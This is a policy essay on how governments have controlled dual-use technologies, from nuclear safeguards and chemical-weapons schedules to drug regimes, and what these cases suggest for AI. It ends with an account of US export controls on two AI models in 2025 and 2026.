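If an area starts the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 60, it should end with 190. A count of 189 leaves one kilogram unaccounted for. Inspectors report this figure with its margin of error. They do not have to prove who took the material or that anyone wanted a weapon, so they avoid the judgments about intention that make the Biological Weapons Convention hard to enforce.

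The amount of missing material that should cause alarm depends on how much a bomb needs. The IAEA sets the threshold at 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20 percent or more, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* argues that the thresholds for weapon-ready material are about eight times too high, which would put the correct figure for plutonium at roughly one kilogram. The 20 percent line is also open to question. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, discusses recent work by Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists on the weapons potential of uranium enriched to just under 20 percent, which some new reactor designs would use as fuel.

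Accounting works less well in large plants. If a reprocessing plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measurements are accurate to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, ten times the IAEA's 8-kilogram threshold. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved material between counts.

### India's test and the supplier controls

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States provided heavy water to run it. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement did not provide for inspections. India then built its own reprocessing plant, extracted plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel, and exploded a nuclear device in May 1974.

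The Indian government called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The term was more plausible then than it sounds now, because American and Soviet engineers hoped to dig canals and harbors with nuclear explosives, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised its members the benefits of such explosions. But the treaty allowed only the nuclear-weapon states to make the devices, and India had never joined. Canada had relied on India's promise of peaceful use without defining "peaceful" or arranging to check that India complied.

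Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main supplier countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common export conditions. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) describes how the United States also opposed planned sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s, and in each case stopped the sale at least partly or obtained stricter safeguards. From 1978 the United States required its customers to accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities, including those other countries had supplied. The Suppliers Group adopted the same condition in 1992, but exempted India in 2008 under American pressure.

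These controls could not contain knowledge. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer working in the Netherlands, took home European centrifuge designs. Pakistan bought many of the parts abroad and eventually built a bomb, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Miller cites research by Scott Kemp showing that countries with fairly modest technical skills can build centrifuges themselves, in plants that give off few detectable signs.

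Inspectors also missed activities that governments hid from them. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered a large secret weapons programme in Iraq, partly close to sites they had been visiting, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995). The CIA had made a related mistake in 1983, when it found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and judged that the country would first need a sizeable foreign reactor. Iraq instead pursued enrichment in secret. In 1997 the IAEA introduced a voluntary additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access and lets them take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared work.

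Iran later showed that accounting for nuclear material does not guarantee control of it. Inspectors estimated that in June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, far more than its civilian programme could plausibly use. Israel and the United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran restricted inspections. By November, the agency had been unable to verify the stock for five months.

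### Does civilian help spread the bomb?

Civilian nuclear help seems to have brought countries other than India closer to nuclear weapons too. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) examined more than 2,000 agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, in which one country promised another nuclear technology, materials or knowledge for peaceful use. Using statistical comparisons and case studies, he found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to complete one, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even of help that seemed harmless, such as training scientists. The likely reason is that trained people and equipment make a weapons programme cheaper, and so more tempting to a government that later feels threatened.

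One objection to the finding is that a government already interested in weapons has good reason to seek civilian help. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, an exchange with Fuhrmann in the same journal. Kroenig's own research links proliferation more narrowly to help with enrichment technology, reprocessing technology or bomb designs. If the danger lies mainly in those transfers, suppliers can sell reactors and withhold the sensitive technology and designs, but if Fuhrmann is right, every civilian nuclear product they sell carries some proliferation risk.

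Miller tested power reactors separately and found that, between 1954 and 2000, countries with a working power reactor started weapons programmes at a rate of 0.17 percent a year, compared with 0.25 percent for countries without one. The lower figure rests on a single case, Argentina, so one more would have doubled it. When Miller also counted reactors under construction, the rate was 0.51 percent for countries with a nuclear energy programme and 0.20 percent for the rest. Most of that gap disappeared once he allowed for industrial capacity, because rich industrial countries are better able to build both reactors and bombs. The remaining difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

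Miller thinks that nuclear energy programmes create political obstacles that offset the technical help they give with building a bomb. They attract scrutiny from inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies, and they give a country something to lose. Thirty-one countries had working nuclear energy programmes when he wrote, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. A government caught building a bomb could therefore lose the fuel for its power stations.

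Both researchers could be right, because they studied different things. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power without starting to build a power reactor. Miller left out research reactors, the kind that gave India its plutonium. His results therefore offer some reassurance about selling inspected power stations that depend on imported fuel, but not about supplying a research reactor without inspections. Sagan's 2011 review, *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, concluded that researchers still lacked robust knowledge of how civilian nuclear power affects the spread of weapons. Later studies have narrowed the disagreement but not settled it, because there are so few weapons programmes to compare.

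### Fewer nuclear states than expected

In 1963 President Kennedy speculated that ten countries might have nuclear weapons by 1970, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Nine countries have them today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Lack of capacity only partly explains why so few countries have nuclear weapons, since 31 countries could enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium at some time between 1939 and 2012.

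In *Waltz Responds*, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz gives the treaty little credit and argues that most countries feel secure enough without the bomb. Many of them had a nuclear-armed ally. But the treaty may add to that sense of security, because a government has less reason to want a bomb if inspectors regularly confirm that its neighbors are not building one. Miller suggests that the gloomy forecasts also failed partly because they frightened governments into imposing controls. The small number of nuclear states is therefore good evidence that proliferation was never inevitable, but weaker evidence that inspections prevented it.

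### Chemicals that are both weapons and products

Chlorine disinfects drinking water, and the German army used it as a weapon in 1915. Banning chlorine would be impractical, so the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, restricts chemicals according to their intended use. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and holds only types and amounts that suit that purpose. The same rule covers the ingredients of toxic chemicals.

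Since inspectors cannot watch every chemical, the convention also sorts the most worrying ones into three lists, called schedules, by their danger and civilian use.

- Schedule 1 contains chemicals with almost no civilian use, such as the nerve agents sarin and VX. A member country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for research, medical or protective purposes.
- Schedule 2 contains chemicals with some civilian uses that industry does not make in very large amounts. One is thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas. Countries must declare plants that handle more than set amounts, and the larger ones are open to inspection.
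- Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk. Phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War, is now an ingredient of plastics. Countries declare plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year of such a chemical, and inspectors can visit those that make more than 200.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) normally carries out about 240 industrial inspections a year. Its inspectors check a plant's equipment and records against what the government has declared. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member country, but none has ever done so.

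Chemical companies had a commercial reason to support the convention, because it restricts members' trade in scheduled chemicals with non-member countries. The main American industry association lobbied for the United States to join, partly to avoid losing foreign customers.

Because the convention bans purposes, it also covers newly invented chemicals. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned a former Russian spy with Novichok, a nerve agent that was not on any of the convention's schedules, but using it as a weapon was still illegal. Members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 the following year, which brought them under the stricter rules on declaration and inspection.

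Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, member countries have destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons while inspectors checked the work. The United States finished last, in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. No other treaty has eliminated an entire declared class of weapons of mass destruction under inspection. But the two largest owners, Russia and the United States, gave up relatively little, because both had nuclear weapons and their ageing chemical stocks were dangerous to store.

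Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and other countries helped to remove and destroy them. But the government had not declared everything. Investigators later found that its forces had used sarin again in 2017 and repeatedly dropped chlorine on towns. The convention's schedules of controlled chemicals do not include chlorine, so its industrial inspections would not have revealed chlorine being diverted to weapons.

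The investigators could identify the attacker but could not stop the attacks. Russia, Syria's ally, used its veto in the UN Security Council to end one investigation and block penalties. The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, eight years after Syria joined. After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the programme, about four times as many as Syria had originally declared.

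### What nuclear comparisons can show

Writers on AI draw heavily on this history, especially the nuclear part. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear precedents. Many critics call the comparison misleading because AI is mostly software, private companies lead its development, and experts disagree about its dangers. Hatz replies that even without a close resemblance, a comparison can supply concepts such as deterrence, warn against approaches that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. In 1946, for example, American officials seriously proposed international ownership of dangerous nuclear activities.

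This defence works best when researchers use the analogy for concepts and imagination, which require no prediction. Warnings need more support because they are predictions. The Soviet Union rejected the 1946 plan largely because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead, and some of the works Hatz reviews conclude that a similar AI proposal would fail. That follows only if today's rivals would see their interests in much the same way, so the resemblance still matters. Hatz also selected works that drew lessons from nuclear history and excluded those that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case in enough depth. The review is therefore better evidence of how researchers use the comparison than of how often it misleads them.

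Comparing particular features is more reliable than comparing whole technologies. For example, the proposal to control AI chips the way governments control uranium depends on whether chips are as scarce and as easy to track. Hatz notes that chips give off no radiation to help inspectors find them, and that nothing in the nuclear field closely matches the release of a trained model's weights.

Most nuclear crises, Röhrlich writes, involved disputes over where to draw the line between peaceful and dangerous uses. She warns against the belief that nuclear technology came with a clear line that AI lacks. India and Canada disagreed about whether a nuclear explosion could be peaceful, and Iran and its opponents disagreed about how much enrichment a civilian programme needs. Nuclear material was physically measurable, but governments had to negotiate how much of it a country could have and how the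 country could use it.

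## Which conditions made channeling work in the past?

Governments have argued over where peaceful work ends and dangerous work begins in nuclear technology and most other dual-use technologies. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) gives the most systematic account of when states can agree to limit a technology's military uses and verify compliance. Its theory covers arms control agreements between rival states, but not the supervision of doctors or companies. The cases from medicine, biology and cryptography suggest several further conditions.

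### Detecting cheating without disclosing secrets

States that agree to limit a weapon can check each other's compliance with spies, satellites or inspectors. But an inspector who sees enough to detect cheating may also learn things the host has good reason to hide, such as the weaknesses of its other weapons or its companies' trade secrets. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build superintelligent AI, credits this point to Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argued in 2020 that the conflict between transparency and security is a main reason arms control fails.

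Vaynman and Volpe argue that two features of a technology determine how severe this conflict is. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether the military version needs a different production process, how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly an owner could convert a civilian version. A battleship has heavy armour and large guns that no cargo ship carries, while many military drones look just like commercial ones. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are harder to tell apart.

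Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Cheap technologies with many uses turn up in many places, so inspectors checking one thing also see others. Checking that a factory makes no armed drones could reveal how a country builds the power systems for all its drones. Nuclear plants are expensive and usually isolated, and touring one teaches a visitor little about tanks or aircraft.

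Together these features produce four situations.

- If a technology is easy to distinguish and has few uses, states need little inspection, and inspection reveals little. Agreement should be easiest here.
- If it is hard to distinguish but has few uses, states need intrusive inspections and can usually tolerate them.
- If it is easy to distinguish but has many uses, inspections would reveal too much, but states can often rely on their own intelligence instead.
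- If it is hard to distinguish and has many uses, states need close inspections and cannot accept them. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone".

The test of the theory used a list of 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, checked against every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. Some technologies changed over time, so there were 29 episodes to compare.

Only two episodes involved technologies that were easy to distinguish and had few uses, and both produced agreements. Five fell into the dead zone of technologies that were hard to distinguish and widely used: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, recent drones, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The only agreement among them was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. Among the six technologies that were hard to distinguish but had few uses, states accepted inspections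 of nuclear and chemical plants but reached no agreement on early rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles. States limited many of the other sixteen, which were easy to distinguish and widely used. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, for example, needed no inspectors because intelligence services could recognise a warship in the shipyard.

Technologies that changed over time provide the best evidence, because the same rivals were negotiating before and after the change. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its spacecraft and its missiles, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centers. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides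 agreed on limits.

Satellites became harder to control over time. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 kept nuclear weapons out of orbit without providing for inspections, because American officials were confident they could recognise a nuclear weapon there. A decade later, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armies and businesses depended on satellites for many purposes. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned anti-satellite weapons. Three rounds of talks on such a ban failed between 1978 and 1989.

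Relations between the superpowers also changed in those years, and reconnaissance improved, so these comparisons don't completely isolate the technology's effect. The dataset has other weaknesses: two of the four groups are very small, Vaynman and Volpe treat several episodes as neutral because other causes could explain them, and they assigned the technology ratings themselves. But they left out supporting technologies such as cryptography, most of which would have landed in the dead zone and made their results look stronger. They reasoned that states had little to gain from jointly limiting these technologies, so the absence of a treaty would prove nothing.

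The theory also explains why states reach agreements better than it explains whether those agreements work, since a treaty can be verifiable without preventing much harm. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone, and suggest that states should then try to control what others do with a technology instead of what they possess, which is close to channeling. They acknowledge that under this approach states can respond to a violation only after it has done damage. That may be tolerable for a small cyberattack, but not for an epidemic.

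### Seven conditions

The history of supervised technologies points to seven conditions that help channeling work. The most basic is separability, which means that a supervisor can tell harmful uses from beneficial ones and block the harmful ones without losing much of the benefit. Pregnancy tests made this possible for thalidomide, but nothing comparable existed for encryption. Separability can sometimes be created, as Turkey did by changing how farmers harvested poppies. For AI, Hatz cites a proposal to make permitted and restricted systems technically easier to tell apart.

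Visible use means that the supervisor can see who uses the technology and for what. A use can be easy to recognise but hard to see, as with a bomb factory, which any inspector would recognise on entering but first has to find. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five international security agreements and describes a violation or dispute under each. Inspectors confirmed Iran's secret nuclear work only after an opposition group exposed it in 2002. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed more than 50,000 people, and other governments learned its full extent from two defectors.

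A control point is a material, facility or supplier that users cannot easily avoid and that few parties hold. Enrichment plants are one example, and the sole distributor of thalidomide was another. Knowledge has no such control point. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, rejected export controls on dual-use biological research in their 2004 and 2017 reports, according to *Limits of Dual Use* in Issues in Science and Technology.

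Weak outside supply is a separate condition. A control point is worth little if there are plenty of versions or substitutes from sources that the regime does not reach. One company made OxyContin, for example, but users could substitute heroin from other suppliers.

A capable supervisor has the knowledge, authority and staff to judge uses and enforce its decisions. The US Food and Drug Administration has all three, but the unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention has only three full-time staff. International inspectors usually have the knowledge but lack the authority to punish violations, which they can only report to the UN Security Council. The Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls takes every decision by consensus and has no procedure for expelling a member. Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia has used its membership to block updates to the control lists, so other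 countries have had to add their own controls.

One condition was that legitimate users gained more by following the regime than by avoiding it. American biologists who followed the rules kept their grants, and countries that accept nuclear inspections can buy reactor fuel. International agencies also help their members with peaceful nuclear technology or chemistry. Key escrow did not meet this condition because it exposed users to a risk and gave them hardly any advantage.

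The last condition is that errors are recoverable, meaning that someone can notice a failure and correct it before the harm is irreversible. The more recoverable errors are, the more a supervisor can learn by trial and error. The National Institutes of Health could learn this way with gene splicing, but nobody can with pandemic influenza.

The table rates ten regimes on these conditions. "Yes" means the condition held, so "yes" under weak outside supply means that users had few other sources.

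| Regime and result | Separable uses | Control point | Visible use | Capable supervisor | Reason to stay inside | Weak outside supply | Recoverable errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption exports: delay, then retreat | No: one product could serve a bank or an army | Partly: US firms made most popular software | Partly: licences showed buyers, not messages | Yes: the NSA understood the products | No: escrow offered users little | No: foreign firms sold hundreds of products | Partly: officials could repeal rules, but weak code remained |
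| Recombinant DNA: research flourished | Yes: host and gene indicated most of the risk | Partly: universities needed federal grants | Yes: local committees reviewed experiments | Yes: the NIH had experts and money | Yes: compliance protected grants | Partly: companies could work without grants | Yes: a spill of the usual host caused no outbreak |
| Biological weapons ban: long Soviet violation | No: vaccines and weapons need similar equipment | No: many dangerous microbes occur in nature | No: the treaty has no inspections | No: three staff support the treaty | Partly: many states saw little value in the weapons | No: a state can make them at home | No: an epidemic can outrun the response |
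| Pandemic-virus research: still in dispute | No: the same results help vaccines and weapons | Partly: grants matter, but private money exists | Partly: officials see mainly funded projects | Partly: the review panel saw few projects | Partly: researchers keep grants but lose experiments | No: foreign laboratories can continue | No: an escaped virus copies itself |
| Thalidomide: very few exposed pregnancies | Yes: tests identified the patients at risk | Yes: one company distributed it | Partly: enrolment showed patients, not contraception | Yes: the FDA could stop sales | Yes: patients got a legal supply | Partly: buyers' clubs had supplied it before | Partly: a birth defect is permanent but cannot spread |
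| Crush-resistant OxyContin: misuse fell, heroin deaths rose | Yes: patients could still swallow pills whole | Yes: one company made it | Partly: prescriptions did not reveal misuse | Partly: drug regulators had no hold on heroin | Yes: pain patients kept their treatment | No: dealers sold heroin | No: people died before researchers saw the pattern |
| Turkish poppy licences: diversion almost ended | Yes: factories could use straw that smugglers could not easily process | Yes: one state board bought the crop | Yes: cutting left scars on the capsules | Yes: inspectors could walk the fields | Yes: farmers had a dependable buyer | No: other countries supplied heroin | Yes: officials could act before the next harvest |
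| Methaqualone ban: the drug almost vanished from the US | No: patients and partygoers took the same drug | Yes: few factories made the powder | Partly: officials could trace powder better than tablets | Yes: the DEA won foreign help | Yes: patients had other sedatives | Yes: few others could make it | Partly: surveys tracked use, but overdoses were permanent |
| Nuclear energy: fewer nuclear states than feared | Partly: the same plants can make fuel or bomb material | Yes: few countries enrich or reprocess | Partly: inspectors missed secret sites | Partly: the IAEA can inspect but not punish | Yes: many countries import reactor fuel | Partly: Khan's network sold centrifuge technology | Partly: diversion takes time, but a bomb is hard to undo |
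| Industrial chemicals: stockpiles destroyed, Syria cheated | Partly: the lists leave out chlorine | Partly: some ingredients are rare, chlorine is not | Partly: inspectors see declared plants | Partly: the OPCW has weak penalties | Yes: members can trade listed chemicals | Partly: 193 states belong, but chlorine is common | Partly: an attack kills but does not spread |

The channeling regimes for Turkish poppies, recombinant DNA and thalidomide had the clearest results and also met the most conditions. In all three, legitimate uses could be separated from harmful ones, the supervisor was capable, and users had a reason to comply. But one missing condition can matter more than several that are met, as it did for crush-resistant OxyContin, because users could switch to heroin.

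The ratings also depend on each regime's aim. Turkey's licences succeeded in keeping the legal crop from smugglers, but would count as a failure if the aim had been to end heroin use.

### Conditions that help restriction too

A ban also works better when there is a control point, use is visible, the supervisor is capable and outside supply is weak. The ban on methaqualone had nearly all of these advantages, and the drug disappeared from the American market. If a new technology meets these conditions, governments can control it, but the conditions don't help much in deciding whether to restrict or channel it.

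The other three conditions matter more when choosing between the approaches. When legitimate uses can be separated from harmful ones, a ban gives up benefits that supervision could preserve. When legitimate users have a strong reason to stay within the supervised system, they support the supervisor, whereas a ban turns them into opponents or smugglers. The methaqualone ban had few legitimate users to antagonise. Channeling inevitably lets some misuse through, so it is better suited to technologies whose errors are recoverable. The possibility that a single error could be catastrophic, as with mirror bacteria, is a strong argument for restriction.

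Restriction also does more harm the longer it lasts, because people miss chances to learn about the technology. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary of three case studies by the researcher Jeffrey Heninger, uses nuclear power as its main example. Reactors at first became cheaper as companies built more of them. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced construction, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply and safely. Opponents of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight object that nobody has shown it to be safe, but they have also stopped small experiments that might have provided evidence. US Schedule I drug controls similarly impeded research that might have shown whether psychedelics were safe.

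### Weighing the two approaches

A simple formula shows how these conditions interact. Suppose an uncontrolled technology would bring a benefit *B* and a harm *H*. Restriction blocks a share *r* of the benefit and a share *s* of the harm. Channeling blocks a smaller share *f* of the benefit and a share *c* of the harm that is usually smaller than *s*. Under either regime, a share *a* of the blocked misusers and a share *b* of the blocked legitimate users will turn to outside supply.

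After allowing for outside supply, restriction loses r(1 − b)B of benefit and prevents s(1 − a)H of harm. Channeling loses f(1 − b)B and prevents c(1 − a)H. Channeling is therefore the better choice when

(r − f)(1 − b)B > (s − c)(1 − a)H

The left side is the benefit that channeling saves, and the right side is the additional harm that restriction prevents.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the possible benefit B is 100 and the possible harm H is 200. Restriction blocks 90 percent of the benefit and 95 percent of the harm, while channeling blocks 10 percent of the benefit and 70 percent of the harm. With no outside supply, channeling preserves 0.8 × 100 = 80 more benefit than restriction and allows 0.25 × 200 = 50 more harm, so channeling is better. If the possible harm is 1,000, channeling allows 250 more harm and restriction is better. The two approaches break even at a possible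 harm of 320.

Better separation can reverse that result. If channeling could stop 90 percent of the harm instead of 70, restriction's advantage at H = 1,000 would shrink from 250 to 50, again less than 80. Whether a ban is justified therefore depends on both the size of the danger and how much of it a good supervisor would miss.

Outside supply can also favor channeling, mainly by weakening restriction. Suppose the harm stays at 1,000 and channeling's success rate at 70 percent, but 80 percent of blocked misusers find another source and legitimate users do not. The right side then falls to 0.25 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 50, and channeling is again the better choice, by 80 to 50. Channeling now prevents only 140 of the 1,000 units of harm, and restriction prevents 190.

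If legitimate users turn to outside supply at the same rate as misusers, the comparison becomes 16 against 50, and restriction is ahead. Outside supply favors channeling only when misusers turn to it at a higher rate than legitimate users do. That happened with encryption, where careful targets found strong products more readily than office workers did.

The formula assumes that the substitute is as harmful as the original, but heroin was more dangerous than OxyContin. If 60 percent of blocked misusers switch to something twice as harmful, each unit of harm blocked leads to 1.2 units elsewhere, so blocking more people increases total harm. The formula also assumes that a and b are the same under both regimes, although a ban may drive more people to other sources.

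The greatest difficulty is that nobody knows these numbers in advance. A supervisor who overestimates c can tighten the rules later if errors are recoverable. If errors are not recoverable, the estimate of H has to include the worst outcome, and people who disagree about its probability will disagree about the answer. Estimates of the pandemic risk from influenza research differed by a factor of millions.

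### How much can ten regimes prove?

Seven conditions with three possible ratings can combine in 2,187 ways, and the table has only ten rows. That is too few cases to calculate which condition determined the outcome, or whether two of them matter only together. The table could also be missing an important condition. Harris, Acton and Lin compare nuclear, biological and information technology in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* and conclude that no single approach suits all three. One reason is that victims of a biological attack or a cyberattack often cannot identify the attacker, so the threat of retaliation deters these attacks less well than nuclear ones, however good the rules are.

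Hindsight makes the pattern look neater than it was. It is easy to call a supervisor capable after the regime has succeeded, and scientists learned only afterwards that errors with the standard gut bacterium were probably recoverable. Sources can also disagree about whether an effort succeeded. Vermeer counts the talks between the National Security Agency and academics that began in 1979 as a successful effort to build consensus on reviewing cryptography research, while Diffie and Landau describe the outcome as a disappointment for the agency.

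An earlier attempt to rate technologies ran into the same problem. In a 2012 book, the arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker and his co-authors rated 14 biological and chemical technologies as high, medium or low for their risk of misuse and for how easily governments could control them. Only one, a set of miniature devices for making chemicals, scored high on both. In his review for the Arms Control Association, *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*, Michael Moodie praises the method's rigour but asks whether an equally expert group would have reached the same ratings. His question applies equally to the ten regimes here.

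History also does not show what would have happened otherwise. Hatz notes this limit, and adds that the nuclear age happened only once and that the surviving records may be biased. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defends case comparison as a standard way to draw general lessons in fields from economics to public health. The method is most reliable when little changes except the condition being studied. For example, Turkey had the same farmers and smugglers before and after it changed the harvest, and the superpowers negotiated over rockets before and after the military versions became recognisable. Comparing thalidomide with uranium gives much weaker evidence, because almost everything about the two cases differs.

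Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, estimated that protests made Harvard researchers 30 to 60 percentage points more likely to cancel a sunlight-reflection experiment, and made Europe's pause on genetically modified crops in the late 1990s 30 to 50 points more likely. Harrison spent only a few hours on each case and discloses having joined AI protests, so these figures are best read as informed guesses.

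### Where the comparative studies disagree

Wasil and colleagues put verification first, arguing that inspections were vital to the nuclear and chemical agreements and that their absence undermined the ban on biological weapons. But every agreement they studied had a serious violation or dispute, including the three with inspections. Russia, for example, stopped American inspections of its nuclear forces in 2022. The study is good evidence that inspections help states discover and prove violations, but it cannot show how many violations inspections prevented, because the researchers looked for a violation under each agreement.

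Vermeer gives more weight to consensus. Biologists agreed on the risks of recombinant DNA and kept to their pause, whereas encryption policy failed as companies and officials came to disagree. The Internet, Vermeer's fourth case, suggests that consensus can achieve a lot without government supervision. The US government paid for the early research, then handed control to private bodies that set technical standards by open discussion. One of them later refused a US request to alter its protocols so that officials could lawfully intercept communications. The arrangement served innovation well, but the Internet did not at first seem to threaten lives.

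Consensus may also result from the other conditions. Biologists had little to lose from a short pause, whereas encryption companies would have lost sales regardless of how much discussion took place. In addition, Vermeer defines a governance failure as a bad outcome caused by breaking the rules. By that definition, a regime that everyone obeys cannot fail, even if it keeps a useful medicine from patients for decades.

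Matthijs Maas, writing for Verfassungsblog, thinks such comparisons make restraint look rarer than it is. People remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones they abandoned, such as radiological "death dust" and a proposed ten-gigaton bomb. Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states pursued or considered ended without a bomb. People also tend to assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. But some of Maas's examples had little to do with deliberate policy. For centuries, English investors avoided mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them.

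AI Impacts reaches a similar conclusion from highly valuable technologies. It estimates that reflecting sunlight could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at about a thousandth of the cost, yet governments have not pursued it. It attributes this restraint mainly to social norms, which are especially strong when backed by enforceable rules. Regulators also have reason to be cautious, because the public blames them for approving something harmful but seldom for rejecting something useful.

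The benefits in these cases went to society as a whole, so it is unclear how strongly any single company or government was tempted. AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to doubt its own conclusion. A cooler planet would have helped billions of people without making anyone in particular rich, while a company that sold strong encryption could keep the profits. The features that Maas identifies as making it easier for states and companies to hold back voluntarily look weaker for AI. They include a long and uncertain development path with nothing profitable to sell along the way, and a single institution in charge.

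Harrison objects to the common argument that societies have never held back general-purpose technologies such as electricity or the printing press for long. Individual inventors developed many of those technologies, whereas a few very large companies build the most advanced AI models amid competition between the United States and China. Harrison therefore chooses comparisons by who is developing a technology, what they stand to gain and why others want to stop them. By these criteria, nuclear weapons and genetically modified crops are more useful precedents than the printing press, though this leaves fewer cases to learn from. A pause of a few years could still be valuable even if the technology eventually spread everywhere.

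## What happened when the United States put export controls on two AI models?

Until 2025, American export controls affected AI mainly through chips and the machines that make them. The government then tried twice to control AI models themselves. The first attempt was a detailed regulation that officials never enforced. The second was a letter in June 2026 to one American developer, Anthropic, which responded by switching off its two newest models for all customers worldwide.

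### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in January 2025, days before leaving office. Most of it concerned chips, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* lists a new control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the control covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could still send such weights to most destinations without an individual licence, but not to countries under an American arms embargo. The rule did not restrict open-weight models.

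The rule also sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies got preferential treatment, embargoed countries got almost nothing, and the rest faced caps on how much computing power they could import. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that some American allies in the capped group objected.

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave as its main reasons that the paperwork would stifle innovation and that dozens of countries would resent their second-tier status. The bureau promised a replacement but had not issued one when the dispute with Anthropic began.

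Nobody ever had to comply with the rule, so we can't tell from it whether a control on weights works. But its threshold was published, so a developer could work out in advance whether a model would need a licence.

### The order of June 12

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of vetted organisations for defensive security work, the kind of trusted access that Wybitul proposed.

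Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties in the letter but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *美商务部长警告信曝光* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 that describes a copy Bloomberg obtained.

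This case-by-case licence requirement was in practice a ban, because it took effect at once and Anthropic had no licence. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic could not check users' nationality as they logged in, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

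The government reversed the order in stages. On June 26 a second letter let Anthropic's foreign staff, "certain trusted partners" and those partners' foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies were approved. The letter made no such exemption for Fable 5, so for several days nobody could use it, even though it was the version with more safeguards.

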